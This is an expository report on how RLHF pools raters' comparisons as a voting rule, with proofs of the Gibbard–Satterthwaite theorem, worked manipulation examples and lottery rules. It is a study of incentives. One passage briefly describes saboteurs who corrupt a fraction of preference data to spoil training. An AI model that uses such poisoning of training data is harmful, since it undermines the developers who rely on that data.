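# Strategy-proof pooling of raters' preferences

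## Pooled ratings as a vote, and what strategy-proof means

Preference learning is a way of training an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers ask people to compare outputs, usually two at a time, and then adjust the system towards the ones those people prefer. This report uses "rater" for the people the literature calls labelers, annotators or evaluators.

Raters often disagree, and a developer who trains one model on all their comparisons has to settle the disagreement somehow. The procedure that settles it works as a voting rule, whether or not anyone designed it as one. A voter can sometimes get a result she likes better by misstating her preferences on the ballot. A voting rule is strategy-proof if it never gives any voter this opportunity.

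### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual form of preference learning for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard pipeline, which starts from a model that can already write passable answers. A rater sees a prompt and two responses and marks the one she prefers. If she ranks a longer list, developers often split the ranking into pairs. Developers then fit a reward model, a function r that gives every response a number, so that responses that won their comparisons tend to get higher numbers.

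The fit usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that response y beats response z depends only on the difference of their rewards:

P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Equal rewards give each option a one-half chance of being preferred, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-rated option a chance of about 0.73 and a lead of 3 about 0.95. Fitting means choosing r to make the collected labels as probable as possible, or equivalently minimising the sum of log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))) over all labels. A label that the reward model predicts correctly by a wide margin adds almost nothing to this sum, while one it gets wrong by a wide margin adds roughly the size of the margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls this logistic regression on reward differences. Adding 10 to every reward would change no prediction,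 so the rewards don't measure quality in absolute terms.

In the last stage, developers train the policy, the system's rule for choosing an output, to earn high reward without drifting too far from the starting model. In the ideal solution, the probability of a response is proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high reward. If two responses were equally likely at the start and differ in reward by 0.2, the one with the higher reward ends up about 1.2 times as likely as the other when β = 1, and about 55 times as likely when β = 20. A rater who changes the rewards slightly may therefore change the model's behaviour a great deal.

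Practice varies around this template. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) surveys methods such as Direct Preference Optimization, which drops the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that labels can also come from other AI systems or from automatic checks. The voting analogy is of little use for those labels, but developers still hire people to compare outputs. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as excerpted by ConductAtlas, mentions data-work platforms whose workers help improve the company's models through "preference selection" and other tasks.

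Fitting one reward function makes sense if raters are noisy observers of a single truth, but raters often want different things. In an example from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one user likes a detailed answer and another finds it too long, and neither is mistaken. Halpern and colleagues argue that in such cases reward modelling stops being pure estimation and becomes a way of aggregating preferences, which is the subject of social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting.

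### The pipeline in voting terms

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether she can stop taking a prescribed drug. The alternatives are three candidate responses: a plain answer (a), an answer with warnings (b), and a referral to her doctor with no answer (c). The ranking abc puts a first, b second and c last. Of three raters, Ruth ranks the responses abc, Sam bac, and Tess cba. The list of their rankings is the profile. A voting rule is a function that takes any profile and returns one winning alternative. In training, the rule is the whole procedure of fitting and optimising, and the result is what the finished model does.

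Under plurality, the response with the most first places wins, and ties go to the alphabetically earliest response. In this profile each response has one first place, so all of them tie and plurality returns a.

A rule is Pareto-optimal if it never chooses an alternative that every rater ranks below the same other alternative. Ruth and Sam both rank b above c. If Tess did too, a Pareto-optimal rule could not return c, though it could still return a or b. Plurality is Pareto-optimal because a response that every rater ranks below the same other response gets no first-place votes.

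A rule is onto if every alternative wins for some profile. A majority vote between a and b that ignores c is not onto. Every Pareto-optimal rule is onto, since an alternative has to win when all raters rank it first. Not every onto rule is Pareto-optimal. A rule that returns whatever Ruth ranks last is onto, but it returns c when all three raters report abc.

A dictatorial rule always returns the top alternative of one fixed rater. If Ruth is the dictator, the result is a, however Sam and Tess rank the alternatives. An anonymous rule, such as plurality, gives the same result when raters swap rankings. Ruth's dictatorship is not anonymous, because if she and Tess swapped rankings the result would change from a to c. Some rules are neither anonymous nor dictatorial, such as one that counts Ruth's vote twice among a dozen raters.

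Under plurality, Tess's honest report produces a, the response she likes least. If she reports bca instead, b has two first places and wins, and she truly prefers b to a. Her false report is a profitable misreport, meaning one that gives the rater a result she truly prefers to the one her true report gives. A rule is strategy-proof if it allows no rater a profitable misreport, whatever the others report. One such misreport is enough to violate this condition, so plurality with three alternatives is not strategy-proof. Ruth's dictatorship is strategy-proof, because she gets her favourite by telling the truth and nobody else's report affects the result.

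Training data mostly arrive as comparisons, so it helps to restate a profile as pairwise tallies, which give, for each pair, the number of raters on either side. For Ruth (abc), Sam (bac) and Tess (cba) they are:

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first | Raters who prefer the second |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 1 (Ruth) | 2 (Sam, Tess) |
| a against c | 2 (Ruth, Sam) | 1 (Tess) |
| b against c | 2 (Ruth, Sam) | 1 (Tess) |

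Response b wins both its contests, although a won under plurality. A rule whose result depends only on the tallies is called a pairwise rule, or a C2 rule in the technical literature. Most of the methods that Halpern and colleagues survey are pairwise rules. The tallies leave out some of the information in the rankings. For example, two raters who report abc and cba split 1–1 on every pair, and so do two raters who report acb and bca, but c has a first place only in the first profile. Plurality counts first places, so it is not a pairwise rule.

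### Three kinds of false label

A label can misstate a rater's preference for several reasons, and strategy-proofness concerns only one of them.

The ordinary reason is random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) simulates raters who are tired, confused or not paying attention by replacing true labels with uniformly random ones. Real errors are less evenly spread. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports noise in public preference datasets whatever the source of the labels, and argues that it is typically concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts. Raters who make these errors aren't trying to influence the result, and more data or a better statistical model can reduce the effect.

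A saboteur's aim is unrelated to her own ranking of the responses. She wants the training to fail, or somebody pays her to spoil it. Researchers who study this threat typically assume that an adversary corrupts some fraction of the data, and they look for training methods that still work despite the corruption. They do not try to give her a reason to rate honestly, because she has no preference among the results for a rule to satisfy.

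Tess, by contrast, cares which response wins and lies only because the lie gets her a better one. If the rule changed so that lying no longer helped her, she would have no reason to lie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand the aggregation rule. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each rater has her own reward function and values a policy by the average reward it brings her. An honest rater's labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula with her true rewards, while a strategic rater labels as if she had different ones. The training method is strategy-proof if labelling this way never raises her expected reward, whatever data the other raters supply.

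They treat lying as misreporting the reward function rather than flipping single labels. This makes sense because under Bradley–Terry even an honest rater sometimes marks the response she values less as the better one. If she flipped that label, she would be correcting noise rather than manipulating the result.

The three kinds can look identical in the dataset. A report of bca from Tess might be a slip, a prank or a tactic, which is one reason to examine the incentives a rule creates instead of trying to catch liars. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, suspect that poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases are more common problems than strategic behavior.

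### Two alternatives: why honesty is safe

The problem does not arise with only two alternatives. If raters vote between a and b, majority rule with ties going to a is strategy-proof. It is also anonymous, because the result depends only on the vote counts, and Pareto-optimal, because a unanimous favourite wins.

To see why, take a rater who prefers a. Let p be the number of other raters who vote for a, and q the number who vote for b. If she votes honestly, a wins whenever p + 1 ≥ q. If she votes for b, a wins only when p ≥ q + 1. The second condition is stricter, so voting for b never makes a win when an honest vote would not. When the others are tied, or a trails by one among them, voting for b makes b win instead of a. The same argument works for a rater who prefers b, so a false vote either leaves the result unchanged or gives the rater the option she likes less.

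The only property of majority rule that the argument needs is that an extra vote for an alternative never makes that alternative lose. A rule that returns a if at least two thirds of the raters want it, and b otherwise, is therefore strategy-proof too. Fairness distinguishes majority rule from such rules. The classic statement of this is in May (1952), *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, which allows raters to be indifferent and the group to return a tie. May's theorem, also presented in slides by Hansen (2009), states that simple majority is the only rule that gives one definite result for every profile and is anonymous, neutral and positively responsive. Neutral means that if every rater reverses her vote, the result reverses as well. Positively responsive means that if the result is a or a tie, and one rater shifts towards a, the result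 becomes a.

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the counts matter. Suppose the counts are equal and the rule returns a. If every vote is reversed, neutrality requires the rule to return b, but the counts are unchanged, so anonymity requires it to return a. This contradiction shows that equal counts must give a tie. By positive responsiveness, one extra vote for either side turns the tie into a win for that side, and further votes for it preserve the win. A fixed tie-break violates neutrality, but only when the counts are equal, which never happens with an odd number of raters who all have a preference.

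This case resembles practice because, according to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems reduce the labels on each pair to a majority vote before fitting the reward model. If the vote on each pair affected only that pair, raters would have no reason to answer dishonestly.

### Why linked comparisons are different

May thought that group choices over pairs would settle group choices in general. In a 1963 passage that Hansen quotes, Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded modern social choice theory, objected that this holds only if the pairwise choices are transitive. They may not be, even when every rater is consistent. If Ruth still ranks abc but Sam now ranks bca and Tess cab, the majority prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, each by two to one. This pattern is known as a Condorcet cycle.

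A rule that must return one winner has to break the circle. Suppose it takes a majority vote between a and b, then puts the winner against c. With honest votes, a beats b and then loses to c, which is Ruth's worst result. If she votes for b in the opening round instead, b beats a and then beats c with the votes of Ruth and Sam. She prefers b to c, so voting falsely helps her. Her false vote made her preferred response lose the opening round, as the two-alternative proof predicts, but it improved the final result for her because the winner of that round went on to face c.

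A pooled reward model also links comparisons, but less visibly. A label comparing a with b changes r(a) and r(b), which are also used in the comparisons with c. Under idealised conditions, the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda score, the total number of pairwise comparisons each one wins. A better order of rounds would not help in general either, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that with three or more alternatives and no restriction on rankings, every onto and strategy-proof rule is dictatorial.

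### Where ratings are not ballots

Voting theory usually assumes a fixed list of candidates and a full ranking from every voter. But Dai and Fleisig point out that each rater sees a small subset of the possible outputs, that only a few raters see each output, and that the raters may not represent the wider population. A rater therefore has fewer labels to falsify, but when only two or three people judged a pair, her label has a large effect on the result.

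Her labels may not form a ranking. Raheja and Pochhi note that human preferences can form cycles, for instance when different qualities decide different comparisons. Chance alone can also produce cycles. A Bradley–Terry rater who values three responses equally labels each pair by coin flip, and two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. For such a rater, "report your true ranking" has no clear meaning, so Kleine Buening and colleagues define honesty in terms of her underlying rewards.

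Unlike an election, which chooses among the candidates on the ballot, a reward model also generalises, scoring responses that nobody compared, to prompts that nobody saw. All these scores depend on the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a result for rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features: with a broad family of loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry one, the fitted model can score one response above another even though every rater prefers the second. Results about Pareto-optimal voting rules therefore do not automatically apply to reward models.

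The policy may also randomise. If Ruth ranks a first, b second and c third, we can't tell from her ranking whether she prefers b for certain or an even chance of a and c. Kleine Buening and colleagues compare such options by expected reward, which assumes that her preferences have definite strengths and that she cares about averages.

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from these differences. Dai and Fleisig consider strategy-proofness less pressing when there are very many alternatives and the output is a score instead of a winner, though they offer no proof. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, for one published RLHF method that pools diverse raters, a single strategic rater can in the worst case make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad.

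## Which rules are strategy-proof when there are three or more alternatives

Under majority rule between two alternatives, no one gains by voting falsely. With three alternatives, Tess gained by voting falsely under plurality, and Ruth did so under a two-round majority vote. In 1961 the philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson conjectured that voting systems with three or more alternatives generally have this weakness. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved the conjecture for all nontrivial voting systems that don't use chance. The economist Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975.

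### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

When there are three or more alternatives and every rater may submit any ranking, every voting rule that is onto and strategy-proof is dictatorial.

The converse also holds, since no rater can gain by lying under a dictatorship. So for k raters, exactly k rules are onto and strategy-proof, one for each possible dictator. For example, three raters, Ruth, Sam and Tess, can rank three alternatives in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, so there are 3^216 possible voting rules, a number with 104 digits. Of these, only the dictatorships of Ruth, Sam and Tess are both onto and strategy-proof.

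Textbooks differ in how they state the first premise. Demuynck (2026), in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, assumes unanimity, meaning that an alternative wins whenever every rater ranks it first. Endriss (2019), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, notes that it is enough for at least three alternatives to be able to win, even if others never do. The dictator then gets her favourite among those that can win.

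For a strategy-proof rule, being onto, being unanimous and being Pareto-optimal are equivalent. The proof of this equivalence uses a lemma in Demuynck's notes. If x wins and a rater changes her report so that everything she ranked below x stays below it, then x still wins. If some other alternative y won instead, the rule would not be strategy-proof. If she originally ranked y above x, she would gain by misreporting the new ranking. If she originally ranked y below x, then y is also below x in the new ranking, and a rater who truly held the new ranking would gain by reporting the old one.

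Any rule that is onto and strategy-proof is also Pareto-optimal. Because the rule is onto, each alternative x wins under some profile. By the lemma, x still wins if every rater moves it to the top and reorders the other alternatives in any way, so x wins whenever every rater ranks it first. Now suppose every rater prefers x to y but y wins. If they all move x to the top, no alternative that was below y rises above it, so y still wins by the lemma. But every rater now ranks x first, so x must win, which is a contradiction.

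It follows that the only Pareto-optimal and strategy-proof rules are dictatorships, and that under any onto rule that treats two or more raters alike, some rater can gain from a false report in at least one profile. A developer who wants to choose one response from three or more, let raters rank them freely and give every rater the same weight has to accept that possibility.

### The proof for two raters

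*The proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem revisited* (Svensson and Reffgen, 2014) proves the theorem for two raters and then extends it to any number. *Manipulation of social choice functions under incomplete information* (Gori, 2019) adapts this argument to three alternatives and to profiles in which no two raters hold exactly opposite rankings. The argument is shorter if opposite rankings may occur.

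Suppose Ruth ranks abc, Sam ranks bac, and a Pareto-optimal, strategy-proof rule pools their rankings. Both prefer a to c, so the rule returns a or b. Suppose it returns a.

If Sam changes his report to bca while Ruth still reports abc, a still wins. Both reports put b above c, so c can't win. If b won, Sam could gain by reporting bca when his true ranking was bac, because he would get b instead of a. A strategy-proof rule doesn't allow this, so b can't win either.

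Suppose Sam's true ranking is bca. If he reports it when Ruth reports abc, a wins, which is his worst result. Any report that changed the result would benefit him, so under a strategy-proof rule no report can change it. So when Ruth reports abc, a wins whatever Sam reports. The same must hold when Ruth reports acb, because otherwise, if acb were her true ranking, she could report abc instead and get her favourite. Ruth therefore gets a whenever she ranks it first.

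A rater controls an alternative if it wins whenever that rater ranks it first. The earlier argument applies to any two alternatives x and y. Suppose Ruth ranks x first and y second, and Sam ranks y first and x second. If x wins, Ruth controls x. If y wins, the same argument with the names exchanged shows that Sam controls y. So for every choice of x and y, either Ruth controls x or Sam controls y. But Ruth can't control one alternative while Sam controls a different one, because if each ranked the alternative they control first, both alternatives would have to win.

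Since Ruth controls a, Sam controls neither b nor c. With x = b and y = c, either Ruth controls b or Sam controls c. Sam does not control c, so Ruth controls b. With x = c and y = b, she controls c for the same reason. Ruth therefore controls a, b and c, so she is a dictator. If the rule had returned b at the start, Sam would have been the dictator.

The third alternative matters in this last step. With only a and b, setting x = b and y = a shows that either Ruth controls b or Sam controls a, and nothing rules out Sam controlling a. For example, under majority rule with ties going to a, Ruth and Sam each control a, and neither controls b. The proof hardly changes with more than three alternatives. Ruth and Sam rank the extra ones below x and y at the start, and Sam then moves x to the bottom of his ranking in one step.

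### From two raters to many

The induction in Demuynck's notes treats two raters as one. Suppose a Pareto-optimal and strategy-proof rule pools the rankings of Ruth, Sam and Tess. On the profiles in which Ruth and Sam submit the same ranking, it works as a rule for two raters, the pair and Tess. This two-rater rule is still Pareto-optimal. It is also strategy-proof, because if the pair could gain by switching together to a false ranking, they could switch one after the other, and at least one of the two switches would improve the outcome by their shared true ranking. The strategy-proofness of the three-rater rule excludes such a switch. By the result for two raters, either Tess or the pair is a dictator on these profiles.

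Suppose it is Tess, and she ranks a first. Suppose also that another response, b, wins when Ruth and Sam report different rankings. Ruth could make a win by copying Sam's ranking. Since the rule is strategy-proof, this can't be a gain for her, so she must rank b above a. Now suppose Sam's true ranking is the same as Ruth's. If he reports it, a wins. If he reports his earlier ranking instead, b wins, which he prefers. He would then gain by misreporting, which contradicts strategy-proofness. So b can't win, and Tess is the dictator even when Ruth and Sam disagree.

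Suppose instead that the pair dictates. With Tess's ranking fixed, if Ruth and Sam both rank x first, x wins, since otherwise Sam could get x by copying Ruth's ranking. By the two-rater result, one of them dictates, but Tess's report might determine which. Suppose Ruth dictates when Tess reports abc, and Sam dictates when Tess reports bac. If Ruth ranks b first and Sam ranks a first, a Tess who truly ranks abc gets b by telling the truth and a by reporting bac, so she gains by lying. Any two different rankings disagree about some pair of alternatives, so the same construction works for any two reports by Tess. The dictator is therefore the same person whatever Tess reports. For four or more raters, the same argument works by merging two of them and putting each of the others in Tess's place.

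The original proofs instead relied on Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. As Endriss explains, Arrow's theorem implies the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem, under which every onto rule with the property in Demuynck's lemma is dictatorial when there are three or more alternatives. Strategy-proof rules have that property, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem follows.

Strategy-proof rules can be forced to be dictatorial even when some profiles are excluded. Gori proves this for three alternatives when the rule only has to handle profiles without opposite rankings. *Strategy-proofness on the Non-Paretian Subdomain* (2015) proves the same for rules with at least three possible winners that face only profiles in which no alternative is unanimously worse than another. A developer therefore cannot escape the theorem by removing the obviously bad responses before asking the raters. Some stronger restrictions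 do help, such as assuming that the responses lie on a line and that every rater prefers those closer to her own ideal.

### Rules that lack one of the properties

Each premise of the theorem excludes some cases. The table compares five rules for choosing among three alternatives with three or more raters. Ties go to the alphabetically earliest response.

| Rule | Onto | Non-dictatorial | Strategy-proof |
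|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's dictatorship | yes | no | yes |
| Majority between a and b, ignoring c | no | yes | yes |
| Borda | yes | yes | no |
| Plurality | yes | yes | no |
| Runoff | yes | yes | no |

The majority vote between a and b is strategy-proof because only two responses can win, but c loses even if every rater ranks it first. A constant rule, which always returns the same response, is strategy-proof because raters cannot change the result. Endriss's version of the theorem still applies to a rule that ignores some of the responses if three others can win.

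Borda's rule, which returns the response with the highest Borda score, is not strategy-proof. Nisarg Shah's lecture slides give an example with four responses. Two raters rank bacd and the third ranks abcd, so b wins with a score of 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 against 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 for a. If the third rater instead reports acdb, placing b below two responses she likes less, b drops to 6 while a stays at 7, and her favourite wins. Neither count is tied, so the manipulation doesn't depend on the tie-breaking rule. The slides also include a retort attributed to Borda, that his scheme was "intended only for honest men".

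Tess's lie under plurality was of another kind, because she abandoned a favourite that could not win.

A runoff does not solve this problem, even though it eliminates the response with the fewest first places and lets that response's supporters choose between the remaining two. In one of Gori's examples, two of five raters rank abc and the others rank bca, cab and cba. Response b has only one first place and is eliminated, its supporter sides with c, and c beats a by three to two. If one of the two abc raters instead reports bac, a has the fewest first places and is eliminated. The other abc rater then sides with b, which beats c by three to two, so the rater who misreported gets her second choice instead of her last.

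### Reports that are not rankings

A developer can't get round the theorem by asking for something other than rankings. Gibbard's 1973 theorem also covers rules where raters score each response from 0 to 10, mark the ones they find acceptable, or label pairs without having to be consistent.

Gibbard's theorem concerns game forms, which give each rater a set of possible reports, of any kind, and return one alternative for each combination of reports. A game form does not specify what the raters want. A report is dominant for a rater with a given ranking if, whatever the others report, no other report gets her a result she prefers. Charlotte Vlek, in *Allan Gibbard*, defines a game form as straightforward if every rater has a dominant report for every ranking she might hold. By the theorem, a straightforward game form with at least three possible results has a dictator, who can bring about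 any of these results whatever the others do.

Gibbard proved this general theorem in order to settle the question about voting, but one can also derive it from the theorem about voting. Suppose a game form g is straightforward, and write σᵢ(Pᵢ) for a dominant report of rater i when her ranking is Pᵢ. Build a voting rule v that asks for rankings, looks up each rater's dominant report and enters it into the game form on her behalf:

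v(P₁, …, Pₖ) = g(σ₁(P₁), …, σₖ(Pₖ))

The rule v is strategy-proof because a false ranking only changes the report that v enters for a rater, and no report does better for her than her dominant one.

The rule v can also return every result that g can. If some set of reports makes g return x, we can replace those reports one at a time with dominant reports of raters who rank x first. Each new report does at least as well for such a rater as the one it replaced, so g still returns x after every replacement. If g has three or more possible results, v does too, and v is dictatorial.

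The dictator of v has the same power in g. Suppose she submits her dominant report for a ranking with x first, but the others submit reports that produce a different alternative, y. If we replace their reports one at a time with dominant reports for rankings with y first, the outcome stays y by the same reasoning. Then v returns y although its dictator ranks x first, which is impossible.

With other kinds of report, a rater may be unable to tell which report is best without guessing what the others will do. Suppose three raters mark the responses they find acceptable, and the response with the most marks wins, with ties broken alphabetically. Ruth prefers a to b and b to c. If one of the others marks only b and the other only c, she should mark only a, which then wins a three-way tie. If she marked b as well, b would win. But if one of the others marks only c and the other marks b and c,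 she should mark both a and b, because b then ties with c and wins. If she marked only a, c would win. Neither of her reports contradicts her ranking, so she may not need to lie.

The theorem also applies to pairwise labels, so letting a rater submit cycles as well as rankings doesn't give her a dominant report. It applies to procedures that choose each question based on earlier answers too, because these are game forms in which a rater's report is her whole plan for answering. It doesn't cover procedures that use chance, which allow somewhat more strategy-proof rules.

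Raters may also have no complete ranking, for instance because they can't compare two very different responses. In *Generalizing the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, Reffgen (2011) proves that the theorem still holds for a certain class of partial preferences. In *Aggregating partially ordered preferences*, Pini, Rossi and colleagues let raters leave any pair uncompared and let the rule return a set of winners. They extend the definition of strategy-proofness to such sets and call a rule onto if each alternative is the sole winner for some profile. They show that with two or more raters and three or more alternatives, every strategy-proof and onto rule has a weak dictator, meaning a rater for whom the winners always include an alternative to which she prefers no other.

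A weak dictator can be much less powerful than a dictator. For example, if a rule returns every alternative that is unbeaten in some rater's ranking, every rater is a weak dictator. But when rankings are complete and the rule picks a single winner, a weak dictator is an ordinary dictator, and the theorem of Pini and colleagues reduces to the original one.

### Ruling out only some lies

Strategy-proofness rules out every profitable lie, however large. A rater who ranks abc might be willing to swap a and b in her report but ashamed to reverse the whole ranking. A weaker condition would therefore require only that no rater gains from a small lie. According to Gori, Shin Sato studied such a condition in 2013 and found that it still leads to an impossibility if raters may hold any ranking.

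The reason is that if raters can never gain from a small lie, they can never gain from a large one either. A small lie swaps two adjacent alternatives in the rater's true ranking. Suppose no rater can gain from a small lie, and a rater who ranks x directly above y reports them swapped. If the result changes, it must change from x to y. A change from y to x would give the rater a result they prefer. For any other change, the true and reported rankings order the old and new results the same way, so a rater who held one of these rankings would gain by reporting the other.

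A rater who truly ranks abc can reach a large lie, such as cba, by exchanging one pair of neighbours at a time, passing through bac and bca. Each exchange moves a response below one that she likes less, so if the result changes, it changes for the worse, and the whole lie can't benefit her. Any false ranking can be broken into steps of this kind, so a rule that is safe against small lies is strategy-proof, and if it is also onto, it is dictatorial.

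Another idea is to tolerate profitable lies but limit how far a small change in one rater's ranking can move the result. Gori describes a condition of this kind, called bounded response, which Nozomu Muto and Sato proposed in 2017. When a rater swaps two neighbours in her ranking, the result must either stay the same or move to an alternative next to the old result in her original ranking. Every strategy-proof rule satisfies this condition, because if she ranks x just above y and then swaps them, the result can change only from x to y. Some rules that are not strategy-proof satisfy it too, but Muto and Sato proved that a Pareto-optimal rule with bounded response is dictatorial.

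Plurality breaks the condition. Suppose two of four raters rank c first, the other two rank a first, and a wins the tie. One of a's supporters, whose ranking is abc, then exchanges a and b in her report. Now c wins with two first places, while a and b have one each. The exchange moved the result from the top of her ranking to the bottom, skipping b.

Her lie hurt her, so bounded response requires stability more than honesty. A developer might still want it, to keep one careless label from sharply changing the model's behaviour. Gori cites an even weaker condition of this kind, published in 2018 by Donald Campbell, Jerry Kelly and a co-author. Plurality and Borda satisfy it on profiles where they have a single winner, but no tie-breaking rule makes them satisfy it on all profiles. When three further requirements are added, one of which is that only first places count, again only dictatorships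 satisfy them all.

Reffgen proves that under every onto and non-dictatorial rule, some rater can, at some profile, gain by misreporting and get her best or second-best alternative. When there are three alternatives, this adds nothing to the fact that some rater can gain by lying, since any improvement ends in first or second place. But it also excludes, for example, a rule for twenty candidate responses under which lying could only turn a rater's nineteenth choice into her eighteenth.

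### How often a false report can pay

The obvious objection is that the theorem guarantees only the existence of at least one manipulable profile, where at least one rater could gain by misreporting their preferences. *Barriers to manipulation in voting* points out that *manipulation* is a technical term here and implies no moral judgement. If only one profile in a billion were manipulable, developers could reasonably ignore the problem.

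For small groups the proportion is much higher. With three raters, three alternatives and alphabetical tie-breaking, 36 of the 216 profiles are manipulable under plurality, or about 17%. If two raters share a favourite, it wins, and the third rater cannot change the result. Manipulation is therefore possible only among the 48 profiles in which all three favourites differ and a wins the tie. In these profiles, the rater who ranks b first can make c win by voting for c, and gains if her ranking is bca. The rater who ranks c first can make b win by voting for b, and gains if her ranking is cba. At least one of these rankings occurs in three quarters of the 48 profiles. A similar count for Borda gives 51 manipulable profiles, or about 24%.

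In large groups, a single rater's report seldom changes the result, because it can do so only when the others are nearly tied. If 100 people vote between two options by tossing coins, they split evenly about 8% of the time, and 10,000 people do so about 0.8% of the time. Near-ties under plurality become rarer at a similar rate, and much faster if opinion clearly leans one way. The objection therefore has some force for a vote among thousands of raters on a short list of responses. It has less force for ordinary preference data, where only a few raters see each output, as Dai and Fleisig noted.

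In *The Geometry of Manipulation*, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel prove a quantitative version of the theorem for neutral rules with four or more alternatives. A rule is neutral if renaming the alternatives in every ranking renames the winner in the same way. They prove a lower bound on the chance that a profile drawn uniformly at random is manipulable, and the bound depends on how far the rule is from a dictatorship. For a given number of raters and alternatives, a neutral rule therefore can't make manipulation arbitrarily rare without coming close to dictatorship.

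Uniformly random profiles are a crude model of real raters, who tend to agree that some responses are bad and to split into recognisable groups over others. Manipulable profiles are rarer when raters broadly agree and more common when they split evenly into two camps. Counting profiles also doesn't show whether a rater could recognise her opportunity to manipulate, since a misreport that helps her against one set of reports may hurt her against another.

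## Rules that return a lottery, a set of winners or a ranking

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that return exactly one alternative. A trained language model usually draws its response at random, with probabilities set by training, so Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, treat training as a rule that turns raters' preferences into a lottery over responses. The reward model used in training ranks the responses. A developer might also want only a shortlist of good responses to choose from later. Most of the impossibility result still holds in all three cases, but a few more rules are strategy-proof.

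### Gibbard's theorem on lotteries

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules that use the raters' rankings to give each alternative a probability of being chosen. To determine whether a rater gains from a lie, Gibbard assumes that she attaches a value to each alternative and prefers the lottery with the higher expected value. A rule is strategy-proof if no misreport can raise her expected value, for any values consistent with her true ranking. If Ruth ranks abc, honesty must be best for her whether she likes b almost as much as a or hardly more than c. Her honest report must therefore give her at least as high a chance of a as any other report would, and at least as high a chance of getting either a or b.

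A lottery rule is unilateral if only one rater's report affects the probabilities, and duple if only two fixed alternatives can win. Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof lottery rule is a probability mixture of these two kinds, which means it is equivalent to drawing one unilateral or duple rule from a fixed list, with fixed probabilities, and applying it.

Not every mixture of unilateral rules and duples is strategy-proof. A rule that returns Ruth's last choice, for example, is unilateral but gives her a reason to lie. In Gibbard's full version, a lottery rule is strategy-proof exactly when it is such a mixture and the rules in it meet two conditions. The first is that moving an alternative up a place in a rater's ranking never lowers its probability. The second is that the total probability of a rater's top few alternatives stays the same when she reorders them among themselves and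 the remaining ones among themselves. If some reordering raised that total, a rater who valued each of the top alternatives at nearly 1 and the rest at nearly 0 would gain by reporting it.

These conditions also explain where the two types of rule come from. Suppose Ruth moves y from just below x in her ranking to just above it. Under a strategy-proof rule, this can move probability only from x to y, and the probabilities of all other alternatives stay the same. Gibbard shows that the amount that moves is the sum of two numbers. The first depends only on Ruth's own ranking, and a unilateral rule can reproduce it. The second depends only on which raters prefer x to y, and a vote between x and y can reproduce it. The rest of the proof builds the whole rule from such unilateral rules and votes.

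Gibbard's examples are simple, and he calls them "unattractive". In one, the organiser draws a ballot at random and returns its top alternative. In another, the organiser draws two alternatives at random and holds a majority vote between them, using the rankings already collected. A false ranking matters in the second example only if the rater misreported the pair drawn, and a false vote between two alternatives never helps the rater. But the result can be poor. If every rater ranks three alternatives abc, the draw is b against c a third of the time, and b wins although everyone prefers a.

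Later restatements sometimes narrow the theorem. *Stating the probabilistic Gibbard-Sattherthwaite Theorem* (2013), a blog post, points out that the rules in the mixture may themselves be random. One of its examples is a rule that picks at random among one fixed rater's top few alternatives. With three alternatives and an even draw between Ruth's top two, no mixture of deterministic strategy-proof rules gives the same probabilities. For b to win half the time when she reports the ranking abc, rules that let her choose only between b and c would need half the total weight. The other two pairs would each need half as well, so the weights would add up to 1.5 instead of 1.

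*Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) credits Gibbard with showing that drawing a rater's ballot uniformly at random is the only anonymous, strategy-proof and "non-imposing" lottery rule. This is correct if "non-imposing" means that each alternative wins with certainty for some profile. If it means only that each alternative has some chance of winning, the random pair is a counterexample.

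The theorem also assumes that raters report no ties, although labelling forms often allow them. Suppose Ruth always gets her favourite and, when she ties several responses at the top, Sam chooses among those. Neither can gain by lying. The rule is not a mixture of unilateral rules and duples, because Sam's report matters only when Ruth reports a tie at the top. Gibbard notes, though, that any strategy-proof rule that accepts ties must still behave like such a mixture when no rater reports a tie.

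### Random dictatorship and the missed compromise

A random dictatorship draws one rater, with probabilities fixed in advance, and returns the alternative she ranks first. If every rater has the same chance, this is the same as drawing a ballot from a hat, and each alternative's probability of winning equals its share of first places. The rule is strategy-proof because a rater's report has an effect only if she is drawn, and then an honest report gets her her favourite.

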